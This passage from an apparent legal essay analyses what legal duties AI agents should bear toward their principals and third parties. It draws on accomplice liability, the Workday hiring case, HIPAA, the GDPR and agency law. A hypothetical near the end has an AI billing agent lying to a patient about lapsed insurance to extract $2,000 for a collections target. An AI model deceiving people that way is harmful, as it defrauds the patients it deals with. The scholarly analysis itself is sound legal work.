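Under the federal statute on accomplices, 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), anyone who aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who carries it out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), prosecutors must prove that someone committed the crime and that the helper joined in and tried to make it succeed. A small contribution can be enough, even if it does not advance every element of the crime, but merely being present is not. Prosecutors must also prove that the helper knew about the crime early enough to "opt to walk away".

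A person can be guilty of aiding a crime without having the status that the crime requires. *Standefer v. United States* (1980) concerned a statute that forbids federal revenue officers to accept unauthorized payments. Standefer, who ran Gulf Oil's tax department and was not a revenue officer, approved five holidays for the official in charge of auditing Gulf's tax returns. A jury convicted him of aiding and abetting the official's violation of the statute on all five trips, even though another jury had acquitted the official of that violation on three of them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions. Standefer's two main arguments concerned the acquittals, and neither relied on his lack of a revenue post.

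Conspiracy law works in a similar way. In *Ocasio v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a police officer's conviction for conspiring with the owners of a repair shop, who paid officers to send them damaged cars. The crime was extortion by a public official. The owners could not have committed it themselves, but they could conspire to commit it by agreeing that an officer would. Conspiracy is the less useful doctrine for AI agents because it requires an agreement, and showing that software agreed to something is harder than showing that it helped.

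Suppose the finance director in the share-trading case instead calls an outside broker, reads her the unpublished earnings and tells her to trade before they come out. The broker doesn't work for the company and owes its shareholders no duty. But wilful insider trading is a crime, she knows what the director is doing, and her order completes it. A prosecutor could charge her as an accomplice, whether or not the rules on people who receive tips also bind her in her own right.

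The AI agent has the same information as the broker because the director put it in the instruction. If the agent judges its actions by what would make a human outsider guilty, it should refuse the trade. The separate-helper view therefore leads to the right result here, although this case seemed to be a counterexample.

But the agent can reach that answer only if it knows quite a lot about its principal, including that the company is listed, that the figures are unpublished and that insiders may not trade on them. The rule against helping with crimes is general, but applying it here requires understanding a status duty, which weakens some of the advantage of having few, well-known rules. A defender could keep the list short by leaving out complicity, but the agent would then make the trade, and it would also help an official collect a bribe as long as it received none of the money itself.

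A middle position is that the agent could refuse when the facts in front of it show a crime and otherwise do its work, since an accomplice must know what is going on. It would not have to investigate its principal or audit the principal's compliance. That is a lighter burden than the extension view imposes, and probably the most defensible form of the separate-helper view. For most crimes, a human accomplice needs to know the facts but not the statute, so an agent designed to refuse only when it can identify the statute would be held to a lower standard than the broker.

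### Working through an unknowing instrument

The second half of the same statute, § 2(b), largely prevents a principal from using an ignorant agent to escape the criminal law. It punishes a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if that person "or another" performed it directly. The Congressional Research Service explains that aiding and abetting requires two guilty parties, while § 2(b) requires only one, who can act through an unwitting intermediary. Congress added the provision in 1948 to remove any doubt about crimes committed through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". In 1951 it added the words "or another", which help prosecutors charge people who could not have committed the offence directly.

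*Pereira v. United States* (1954) illustrates the idea. Pereira married a wealthy woman, tricked her into giving him a cheque for $35,000 drawn on a Los Angeles bank, and deposited it at a bank in El Paso, which routinely sent it to California for payment. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for transporting fraudulently obtained property across state lines, although he had not carried the cheque across a state line himself. He had caused the bank to send it by depositing it, and it made no difference that the bank had done nothing wrong.

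A finance director could use AI agents much as Pereira used the bank. Suppose he gives the earnings figures to one agent, which replies only with "buy", and then tells a second agent to buy. The second agent never sees the figures, so even a conscientious human in its place would not be an accomplice. But the director has wilfully caused the trade, and § 2(b) allows a court to convict him as if he had placed the order himself. The court does not need to decide whether the agent is a legal actor or can know anything.

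That supports the separate-helper view, because the law can punish an insider who trades through software without making the software an insider. But punishing the insider doesn't prevent the trade. Under the extension view, the second agent would treat the ban on insider trading as its own duty. It would know that it was buying a listed company's shares on that company's behalf two days before the earnings came out, and its duty could require it to ask whether anyone involved had seen the figures. The duty not to knowingly help someone break the law usually doesn't require such questions.

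Section 2(b) also requires a human who wilfully caused the act. If the accounting system automatically passes the earnings figures to the investment agent and the agent trades on them, perhaps nobody did. Innocent agency would then not apply, because it requires a guilty person acting through the agent, and neither would accomplice liability, because it requires someone who committed the crime.

### What general law still misses

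The larger gap concerns duties that lawmakers enforce without criminal penalties. The Congressional Research Service notes that no general federal statute covers civil aiding and abetting. Even helping someone commit a federal crime creates civil liability only if Congress has expressly provided for it. For example, Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission sue people who knowingly or recklessly help with securities violations, although private investors cannot sue them for aiding and abetting under the main anti-fraud provision. Tort law in many states also holds people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone who commits a tort. But a breach of a regulatory duty is not always a tort, so a helper can often contribute to a breach without breaking any law.

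The age-discrimination case falls into this gap. Congress made the ban on age discrimination in hiring enforceable through civil suits, so there is no crime for the agent to assist. An agent that obeyed only general federal law could keep marking down applicants who graduated long ago, even if the employer had told it why. State law sometimes closes the gap. New York and California both forbid anyone, employer or not, to aid and abet employment discrimination. On the separate-helper view, an agent would then refuse in those states and comply in a state without such a rule, which weakens the argument that general duties are the same everywhere.

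The hospital case is more like the share-trading case than it first appears. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly disclose identifiable health information in breach of the privacy rules, with heavier penalties if the purpose is commercial advantage. A manager who sells patients' diagnoses to a marketing firm may well be committing that crime, and an agent that understood this would have to refuse. But many breaches are merely careless. If the manager wrongly believes that the patients have consented, there may be no crime to assist, and an agent bound only by general law would then send the list.

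Federal law makes it a crime to wilfully deprive a person of constitutional rights while acting with the authority of the state. In the police case, a detective who honestly thinks he doesn't need a warrant isn't acting wilfully. Most unlawful searches lead at worst to a civil suit or to a court's refusal to admit the evidence. An agent bound only by general law would therefore read the messages unless it knew that the detective was deliberately ignoring the Constitution.

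In all of these cases, whether the agent refuses depends on what it knows, and the principal largely controls that. An employer can tell the agent to favour recent graduates without mentioning age. The agent might suspect the purpose, but suspicion falls short of the knowledge required to be an accomplice. According to the Congressional Research Service, accomplices also sometimes escape liability when they are much less culpable than the main offender, and many of them are subordinates. Such leniency makes sense for a frightened junior employee, but it is no reason for a developer to build an agent that helps its principal break the law.

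Neither view changes who answers for a completed breach today, because AI agents have no legal duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes a measure, since enacted, that stops defendants such as the principal from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and point to the fault of others, as PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* (2025) notes. If a legislature gave AI agents legal duties, the extension view would put a disobedient agent in breach alongside its principal in all four cases. The separate-helper view would do so only where the agent had broken a general duty, such as the duty not to help with a crime.

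The table assumes that the separate-helper agent counts complicity among its general duties. The last column applies under either view.

| Case | Agent on the extension view | Agent on the separate-helper view | Who is liable today if the act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: send the patient list to a marketing firm | Refuses | Refuses if it knows that the disclosure is criminal, and otherwise sends the list | The hospital, and the manager too if the disclosure was a crime |
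| Police: read a suspect's messages without a warrant | Refuses, unless a recognized exception applies | Reads them, unless it knows that the detective is wilfully violating the suspect's rights | The detective, unless immunity protects him, and sometimes the city |
| Employer: mark down applicants who graduated long ago | Ranks applicants without using graduation year as a stand-in for age | Marks them down, unless state law forbids helping an employer discriminate | The employer |
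| Listed company: trade on unpublished earnings | Refuses | Refuses, because the instruction shows that it would be helping with a crime | The company and the finance director |

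## Letting duties follow the work that is delegated

An employer that hires an outside firm to choose which applicants to interview has delegated part of the work that discrimination law regulates, but not the work of paying payroll taxes or maintaining fire exits. The delegated-function view divides an AI agent's duties in the same way, according to the work it is given. An agent that ranks applicants would have a duty to observe the ban on age discrimination, whatever it knew about its principal's motives, while one that only booked the interview rooms would not.

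Legislators have already written rules that extend legal duties to the human helpers and outside companies to whom work is delegated. These rules differ in whom they bind and how much they require, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the idea for AI agents.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a California company whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. He says every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

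The federal laws he relied on bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these words only make employers liable for what their agents do, and place no duties on the agents themselves.

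Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes forbid employers to discriminate and count agents as employers, so their plain language also forbids agents to discriminate. Lin limited this to agents to whom an employer has delegated something employers traditionally do, such as hiring or firing. She followed older decisions about human organizations, including a 1982 appeals court decision that held an outside benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women.

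According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than applying its customers' criteria by rote. In her order, Lin treated that as taking part in the hiring decision. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over forty, and with the email service that delivers the rejections. Neither supplier helps decide whom to hire. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person in an office reading résumés. If the statutes made that distinction, she wrote, the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling employers an automated system that paid women less.

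The defendant is Workday, the software's vendor. Lin's order mentions delegation to "an automated agent", but it classes Workday as an agent, and Workday would pay any damages. A judgment against Workday would not make its software a legal actor. The case therefore supports the delegated-function view of AI agents only by analogy. If a duty attached to hiring can pass to an outside company along with the work, a designer has some reason to let it pass to the software too.

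Lin also dismissed several of Mobley's claims, and those rulings help to compare this view with the separate-helper view. Mobley had claimed under California law that Workday aided and abetted its customers' discrimination. Lin dismissed that claim but allowed him to try again, because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew about it. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because the complaint lacked evidence of intent. The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. So at this stage, Mobley could proceed on a duty attached to the work of screening, but not on a duty not to help others discriminate.

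### The employee and the contractor

Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as their employer's agents. Lin thought Workday had raised the argument too late, but answered it anyway. *Miller* rested partly on the limited resources of individual employees and partly on the employer's control over them, since an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Neither reason applied to Workday, a large company whose customers allegedly did not closely control its algorithms.

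In those states, a recruiter on the employer's own staff may have no personal duty under the ban, while an outside company that does the same screening does. This makes it hard to hold an AI agent to the standard of "a human in the same job", because that human's duties depend on whether they are an employee or a contractor. The delegated-function view avoids this problem by basing duties on the work itself.

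*Miller* also suggests a reply, though. An AI agent that an employer configures, monitors and can switch off is at least as easy to correct as a supervisor, so perhaps it needs no duty of its own. This holds only if the employer knows what the agent is doing and wants it to stop. At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about this. If the employer didn't know, it seemed that nobody would be liable unless agents could be.

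### What the later rulings added

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 onward and "were denied employment recommendations". The figure of 1.1 billion applications, often mentioned in accounts of the case, is Workday's own count of those rejected using its software in that period. Workday offered it as a reason not to notify anyone, and Lin replied that the figure ignored the limits in the definition. It also overstates the number of people, since some of the plaintiffs say they sent hundreds of applications. By April 2026 the plaintiffs numbered in the thousands, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).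 Workday can ask the court to undo the preliminary certification once the evidence is in.

In the same order, Lin also explained what it means to take part in a decision. Workday argued that it recommends nobody and that customers can turn off its AI features. But one of those features compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match on a scale that includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Lin held that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if the software could not reject anyone by itself. The collective excludes applicants screened only on criteria the employer chose, because in those cases Workday's product works like the spreadsheet.

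Workday next argued that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. According to HR Dive, she held that the precedent in the applicants' favour remained valid after the end of *Chevron* deference, the courts' former practice of accepting regulators' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

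A May 2026 ruling on evidence may matter more in practice. A magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The applicants will have to use other records to show a disparity.

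No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The company calls the claims false and told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

### A duty that the customer may not have

California law goes further. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (Jenkins, 2023), the state's Supreme Court interpreted the Fair Employment and Housing Act. The act generally bars employers from making medical or psychological inquiries of job applicants and, like the federal statutes, counts an employer's agents as employers. Foley & Lardner's *California Expands Liability Under the FEHA to Business-Entity Agents* explains that the two plaintiffs had job offers, one from a community services organization and one from a fire protection district, that depended on passing a medical screening by an outside firm.

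The court held that such a firm can be directly liable as an employer if it has at least five employees and, on an employer's behalf, carries out activities that the Act regulates. According to the California Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Minutes* (2023), the court did not decide whether, or how much, the employer's control over the firm matters.

Lin applied *Raines* to Workday on June 22, 2026. Many of the plaintiffs live outside California and had applied for jobs outside the state, and Workday argued that it could not be liable as an agent unless its customers were liable too. Lin answered that Workday is liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf" (quoted in Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). For now, Lin found it enough that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from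 its California headquarters.

An employer in Ohio with no connection to California might therefore owe an applicant nothing under California law, while the company that screens applicants for it has duties to that applicant. In that case, the screening company's duties come from the work it does and not from the employer, which never had them.

### Chang's argument from the common law

The federal part of the case still depends on two words in a definition, and a higher court may yet accept Workday's reading of them. *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's essay in the Stanford Law Review, argues that Lin's reading is well founded.

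The threat comes from politics as well as from Workday. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal statutes, supported Mobley in 2024. In January 2025 it took down its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) notes. But Lin's ruling would now be open to challenge if it had depended on the EEOC's view of what "agent" means, because *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, requires courts to find a statute's best meaning themselves.

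Chang replies that the ruling never depended on the EEOC. Title VII does not define "agent", and under *Darden*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, courts presume that Congress uses such legal terms in their established common-law sense. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which gives that sense, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and both agree to this. An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies has agreed, and Workday screens applicants on the employer's behalf, so only the employer's control is in doubt.

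Control is hard to show because Workday's customers cannot inspect its decision rules or watch them operate. Workday could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, outside the statute. Chang answers that the *Restatement* requires only a right to control, even if the principal seldom or never uses it. A customer can switch features off, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. The employer keeps the formal right to control while the vendor makes the moment-to-moment choices, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion."

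This is a good answer to the contractor argument, but it would also apply to ordinary software. A customer can stop using a spreadsheet, change its settings or ignore its output, and nobody thinks the spreadsheet's maker is the customer's agent. Chang separates the two cases by "decisional weight", meaning how much of the decision the employer has handed over, so the argument depends mostly on that test rather than on control. It is also in some tension with Lin's treatment of *Miller*. She distinguished Workday from a supervisor partly because its customers did not closely control it, whereas Chang needs them to control it at least in law. Both can be true, but an appeals court might question whether they are consistent.

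Chang also considers the objection that such liability would cripple the software industry. Staffing agencies and recruiters have operated under it for decades, and vendors and customers can decide by contract who pays. This answers the worry about cost, but such contracts could also weaken the rule. If an employer promises to reimburse Workday for any damages, Workday has less reason to fix its software, unless the employer insists.

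California has since written much the same idea into its employment regulations. Chang reports that rules from October 2025 define an agent as a person who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated decision system. The agent is still the person, who uses the system to do the work.

### The hospital's two kinds of helper

Federal health privacy rules under HIPAA make more precise distinctions. They bind "covered entities", which include most hospitals, and divide those who help a hospital with patient information into two groups.

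The first is its workforce, which includes employees, volunteers, trainees and anyone else whose work is under the hospital's direct control, paid or not. The rules treat what these people do as the hospital's own conduct. Apart from the criminal ban on knowing disclosures, the rules give a records clerk no separate duties. They require the hospital to train its workforce and to have penalties for staff who break its privacy policies.

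Outsiders who handle patient information for the hospital, such as billing companies and consultants, are called "business associates". Until 2009 they answered mainly to the hospital, under their contracts. Congress then made them answer directly to the government for some of the rules. The Department of Health and Human Services now lists ten failures it can pursue them for, including disclosing information without permission, neglecting the required security measures and failing to report a breach. Other duties stay with the hospital. For example, the rules limit what patients can be charged for a copy of their records, but the department says it cannot enforce that limit against a business associate.

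Suppose the hospital runs its AI agent on its own computers, under its staff's direction, and treats it like a member of the workforce. The manager tells it to send the list of patients and diagnoses to the marketing firm. With narrow exceptions, the hospital needs each patient's written authorization for that, so an agent that follows the hospital's rules checks for the authorizations and refuses if they are missing. The hospital does not need authorization to send a diagnosis to another doctor who is treating the patient.

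Now suppose a vendor runs the agent on its own servers. The vendor is a business associate and may not disclose the information in a way that would break the privacy rules "if done by the covered entity" (again with a few exceptions), so the agent should refuse here too. For this duty, the quoted phrase settles the question that the human-equivalent test leaves open, because the comparison is with the principal.

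The two approaches give different results when a patient asks for her records and the manager tells the agent to charge her an excessive fee. An agent with the duties of the hospital's workforce would refuse, but one with the duties of a business associate could send the bill. The hospital would be in breach, but this part of the rules does not bind the agent's vendor. Anyone who wants AI agents to have the duties of outside helpers has to accept results like this or add duties that the statute does not impose.

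If the manager honestly but wrongly believes that the patients have consented, an agent on either route does better than one bound only by general law. A business associate can break the rules without knowing it, although ignorance lowers the penalty. This duty therefore gives the agent a reason to check whether the patients have consented, while the duty not to knowingly assist a crime doesn't.

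Strictly speaking, the software belongs to neither group, since both consist of persons. If the hospital downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own computers, it has no business associate. Chang similarly concludes that, in employment law, the publisher of an open model is not the agent of an employer that runs it. Under current law, whether a vendor has duties alongside the principal may therefore depend on whose computer the agent runs on, even when the agent and its work are the same.

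### Warning the principal

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes a similar division. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. If the hospital were in Lyon, it would be the controller and its software vendor would usually be a processor.

The controller must have a lawful basis for using the data and must tell patients what it does with their data. The processor has fewer duties. It must keep the data secure, keep records of its processing, report breaches to the controller and act only on the controller's documented instructions. A processor that decides for itself why and how to process the data becomes a controller for that processing, with all of a controller's duties.

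A processor that thinks an instruction breaks data protection law must immediately inform the controller, but the regulation does not expressly tell it to refuse. An AI agent built on this model would warn the hospital that sending the list looked unlawful. That would be enough if the manager had made an honest mistake, but useless if he already knew and only he received the warning. However, the controller is the hospital, not the manager, and large hospitals must have a data protection officer. A designer could have the agent send the warning to that officer and hold the list until someone replied.

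### Debt collectors

US debt-collection law is unusual in giving the agent duties that the principal generally doesn't have. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act mainly covers those who regularly collect debts owed to somebody else. These collectors normally may not phone a debtor before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. They must send a notice setting out the debt and the right to dispute it, and must largely stop contacting anyone who asks them in writing to stop. The Act generally doesn't cover a creditor collecting its own debts in its own name, or the creditor's employees, though some states bind creditors as well.

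If a hospital hires a collection agency to pursue unpaid bills, the agency has federal duties that the hospital lacks. It also has some of the hospital's duties, because an agency that receives patients' information for this purpose is a business associate. A rule that copied the hospital's duties onto the agency could not produce that combination. An AI agent treated as an extension of the hospital, and taking its status duties only from the hospital, might find no federal rule against calling a patient at six in the morning.

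The Senate committee that reported the bill in 1977 explained the difference by incentives. Creditors want to keep their customers' goodwill, it reasoned, while an outside collector will probably never deal with the debtor again and often doesn't care what he thinks. An AI agent resembles the collector in having no goodwill of its own to lose, but if it calls in the hospital's name, patients will blame the hospital, so the reason for exempting creditors still applies. The law would probably treat the agent as the hospital's own equipment, and the Act would then impose no duties. If a collection company ran the same agent, the company would be bound, even though the work is nearly identical. Duties here also depend on who the work is for, so "duties follow the work" is only roughly true.

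### Where the view needs help

The delegated-function view fits much existing law, and it is consistent with Kolt, Caputo and colleagues' proposal to hold a diagnostic system to the standards of medical work. It also keeps an agent's duties in proportion to its task, so a records agent has duties under privacy law but not employment law.

The first difficulty with this approach is that it works only where a rule attaches the duty to the work, and many duties have no such rule. Congress wrote such rules in the "any agent" clauses and in health privacy law. Courts sometimes create them too. In 1983 the Supreme Court said that outside lawyers, accountants and consultants can temporarily become insiders when a company gives them confidential information for its own purposes. That would cover a human adviser in the finance director's position of trust. Constitutional duties also follow some government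 work when private parties do it, under separate tests.

The former patient's lawsuit obliges the hospital, as the defendant, to keep its old emails. That duty doesn't come with the work of managing records, and an outside storage company that nobody has subpoenaed would not usually share it. On a strict reading of the delegated-function view, the records agent is allowed to delete the emails when the manager tells it to, unless it knows enough that doing so would count as helping with a crime. A defender of the view could say that preserving evidence is part of managing a defendant's records. But if a duty attaches to work whenever doing the work could breach it, the delegated-function view is the same as the extension view.

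The statutes also contain conditions that make little sense for software. *Raines* requires an agent to have at least five employees, and an AI agent has none. A designer who wants to follow these laws has to use their idea of delegated work but not all of their wording, and so has to make choices that no legislature has made.

The line between taking part in a decision and supplying a tool is harder to draw. Chang considers an intermediate case, HiredScore, a product line Workday acquired in 2024 that recommends candidates to human recruiters. Chang would count the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but usually not if they treat them as one input among several. A court may be able to apply this test by looking back at the evidence, but an AI agent deciding whether a duty applies to it can't easily know how often recruiters overrule it. Treating any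 scoring of applicants as part of hiring would be simpler, and Lin's ruling on "low" scores leans that way.

Other laws can impose duties on a company that makes no decisions. Under the health privacy rules, a company that stores encrypted patient records is a business associate because it keeps the information, even if it has no key to read it. A courier who only carries the records is not a business associate.

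The spreadsheet example leads to an odd result. Suppose an employer tells its AI agent to mark down everyone who left university before 1995. Under Lin's reasoning, the agent's vendor may not be taking part in the decision, because the agent only applies a criterion the employer chose. If the agent had instead worked out from past hires that older graduates rarely get the job, and marked them down unprompted, its vendor could be liable. That distinction makes sense when a court is dividing responsibility between two companies, but it is backwards as a rule for the agent's own conduct. The explicit instruction is easier to recognize as discriminatory, and an AI agent, unlike a spreadsheet, can decline it. A designer who adopts the delegated-function view should therefore ask whether the task is hiring, not who thought of the cutoff.

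## What agency law and respondeat superior transfer

Statutes decide which duties pass to a helper in hiring, health records and debt collection. Many other duties have no such statute, and for those US courts turn to the common law of agency. It can guide the design of AI agents only by analogy, because a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it acts as a go-between (Kleinberger, 2011). Still, judges have often had to decide whether someone who does a job for another person takes on that person's duties, and they have usually decided that the helper does not.

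### What passes up to the principal

Respondeat superior, as stated in section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), makes an employer liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Section 7.07 defines that scope as work the employer assigned or conduct subject to the employer's control, and excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. A hospital therefore pays if its van driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but not if she does so after borrowing the van for a weekend at the beach. This liability is vicarious, so the hospital pays even if it chose the driver carefully and told her to slow down.

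Under section 5.03, the law also treats a principal as knowing any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute points to a federal appeals decision in which roofers opened packages of Tamko shingles with the maker's purchase terms printed on the wrapping. The court treated the homeowners who had hired the roofers as having notice of the terms. As Loewenstein (2013) explains in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, one exception is knowledge that an agent gained while acting entirely against the principal's interests.

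These rules would suit AI agents fairly well. If a patient emails the hospital's agent to withdraw her consent, the hospital should not be able to defend itself by saying that no human read the message. But if a manager knows about the withdrawal and tells no one, agency law does not treat the clerk who posts the patient's file as knowing about it.

An agent can also bind a principal without having the principal's duties or being fully bound herself. Under section 3.05, almost any person can act for another, and her own legal capacity determines only how far she becomes liable. A sixteen-year-old who buys paint for her employer can commit the employer to pay for it, even though she could back out of most contracts she made for herself.

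### An agent's duties are her own

Under section 7.01 of the *Restatement*, an agent who commits a tort is liable for it even if she was following her employer's instructions. Section 7.02 adds the limit that matters most for AI agents, which is that she is liable to an injured person only if she broke a duty she herself owed that person. If only her employer owed the duty, she is not liable for doing the work that broke it, unless the rules on knowingly helping with a wrong apply.

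The Illinois Appellate Court applied this limit in *Bovan v. American Family Life Insurance* (2008). According to the complaint, two men went to the office of Eric Lindsay, an agent for the insurer American Family, in January 2001. One of them posed as Lorenzo Hamilton and applied for a $500,000 policy on Hamilton's life. The impostor was ten years younger than Hamilton, four inches taller and 35 pounds lighter, and the application gave the wrong address and employer. About two days later, the men shot and killed Hamilton. Nobody suggested that Lindsay knew of the plot. Hamilton's estate sued Lindsay and the insurer for negligence.

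Illinois's highest court had already held that a life insurer must take reasonable precautions to ensure that the insured person has consented. The estate argued that Lindsay could be liable because he had actively participated in breaching that duty. The Illinois Appellate Court accepted that the insurer may have owed Hamilton a duty, but held that Lindsay owed him none because he worked for the insurer and had never dealt with the real Hamilton. An older Illinois decision had said that an agent who actively participates in violating a principal's duty may be liable, but the court called that decision an anomaly. The estate's claim against American Family was still pending.

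This ruling is about as direct as agency law gets on imputing duties, and it goes against the extension view. If an AI agent had taken the application instead of Lindsay and the law had treated them alike, the AI agent would also have owed Hamilton nothing.

The court's result damages the extension view more than its reasons do. Only the insurer could decide whether to issue the policy, so the court thought it reasonable to place the burden on the insurer. It compared Lindsay to a manager who dismisses a worker on the employer's orders. Illinois doesn't let the worker sue the manager for retaliatory discharge, because a claim against the employer is enough of a deterrent. These are good reasons not to make a salesman of modest means pay for a company's failure, but they have little bearing on whether a developer should build an agent that notices when an applicant's height is wrong. An AI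 agent might also both take the application and issue the policy, and then the court's point about control would no longer apply.

The Illinois court also described how an agent can acquire a duty of his own. In an earlier case, an insurer's agent allegedly took a man's application and failed to process it within a reasonable time, and the man died before the company could issue a policy. The man's widow could sue the agent, even though he worked for the insurer, because someone who undertakes a service for another person must use reasonable care in performing it. An AI agent that tells a patient it will pass her allergies on to the surgeon has similarly undertaken a service for her. The duty in such cases comes from what the agent undertook, which fits the delegated-function view better than the extension view.

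A human agent thus has the duties that bind everyone, the duties that arise from her own dealings with people, and any duties that a statute adds. Giving an AI agent all of its principal's relevant duties would change this pattern, and anyone who proposes it should defend the change.

### Duties that stay with the principal

Under section 7.06, a principal whom the law requires to protect someone cannot avoid liability by delegating the work. Lawyers call such duties non-delegable, which is a little misleading, because the principal may delegate the work but stays liable if the helper fails. For example, the owner of an office building can hire a firm to maintain its lifts, but in many states a visitor injured because of poor maintenance can still sue the owner.

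The rule prevents evasion without giving anyone a new duty, and it works the same way whether the helper is a person, a company or a program. But it protects the hospital's patients only through the prospect of a lawsuit, so its protection depends on how well lawsuits deter.

Some acts are non-delegable in a stricter sense than duties are. Under section 3.04, if the law requires a person to do something herself, it does not count if her agent does it. A witness, for example, cannot send her secretary to testify for her. An AI agent that performs such an act flawlessly still leaves its principal in breach, so on the extension view it should hand the task back. Rules about who must hold a licence raise a similar problem.

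### Employee or contractor

Respondeat superior applies only if the agent is an employee. Under the *Restatement*, an agent counts as an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how she does the work. In its notes on jury instructions, the Colorado Judicial Branch contrasts this with an independent contractor, whose physical activities the hirer does not control. A hospital pays if its own porter drops a box on a visitor's foot, but if an independent removal firm's worker drops it, the firm usually pays, unless the hospital was itself careless or had a non-delegable duty to the visitor.

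An AI agent could fall on either side of the line between employee and contractor. A hospital that runs one on its own computers can write its instructions, read its logs and switch it off, which looks like the right to control an employee. But nobody at the hospital picks each step, and the agent works too fast for anyone to do so. If a vendor runs the agent and sells the hospital finished work, the vendor looks more like a contractor, and the agent like the vendor's employee.

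The classification matters a lot when the agent commits an ordinary tort that nobody ordered, but much less when the hospital itself owes a non-delegable duty, because the hospital is then liable either way.

### One claim against a hospital, worked twice

Suppose a hospital billing clerk who is behind on the month's collections phones a patient and tells her that her insurance has lapsed and she must pay $2,000 today or lose her appointment. The clerk can see on her screen that the insurance has not lapsed. The patient pays. Now suppose an AI agent makes the same call, with access to the same record and a collections target in its instructions. No one at the hospital told the clerk or the agent to lie, and the hospital took reasonable care in choosing and supervising both.

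| Step in the claim | Human clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did the worker commit a tort? | Yes. She lied to get money and the patient relied on the lie, which is fraud. | Not as the law stands. The statement was just as false and the loss is the same, but the agent had no duty to break. |
| Was the worker an employee? | Yes. The hospital controls how she does her job. | Only by analogy, because the definition covers persons. |
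| Was it within the scope of the work? | Yes. The hospital had assigned her to collect bills, and the lie served that purpose. | Yes, by the same reasoning. |
| Who is liable under respondeat superior? | The hospital, and the clerk remains liable too. | Nobody. |

A respondeat superior claim against an AI agent's principal fails at the first step. This is a problem for scholars who want to use the doctrine to hold principals liable for the "torts" of their AI agents, and O'Keefe considers it a reason to give the agents actual duties.

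It is a good reason, but it helps less with status duties than one might expect. In the patient list example, the manager tells the agent to send the list, so the hospital authorized the act. Under section 7.04 of the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for what an agent does with actual authority if the agent's conduct is a tort, or if it would have been a tort had the principal done it. The second alternative applies even if the agent committed no wrong. If the state treats a hospital's breach of confidence as a tort, the hospital is therefore liable even if its clerk owed the patients no duty personally. The Illinois court relied on a similar distinction when it noted that an insurer's liability for breaking its own duty would be direct, not derived from Lindsay's.

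The missing tort therefore matters most for acts that nobody ordered and that would be wrong for anyone to do, such as the lie about the insurance. O'Keefe's point about respondeat superior supports making AI agents legal actors, but it does not help to choose between the three views, because all of them would give an AI agent the duty not to commit fraud.

### Ways to supply the missing tort

The human-equivalent test is one way to repair the claim. A court would ask whether the phone call would have been a tort if a human had made it, and hold the hospital liable if so. O'Keefe accepts that this would work but objects that it requires an extra change to the law, whereas actual duties would solve this problem along with others. The test is easy to apply to the billing call because it makes no difference which human we imagine.

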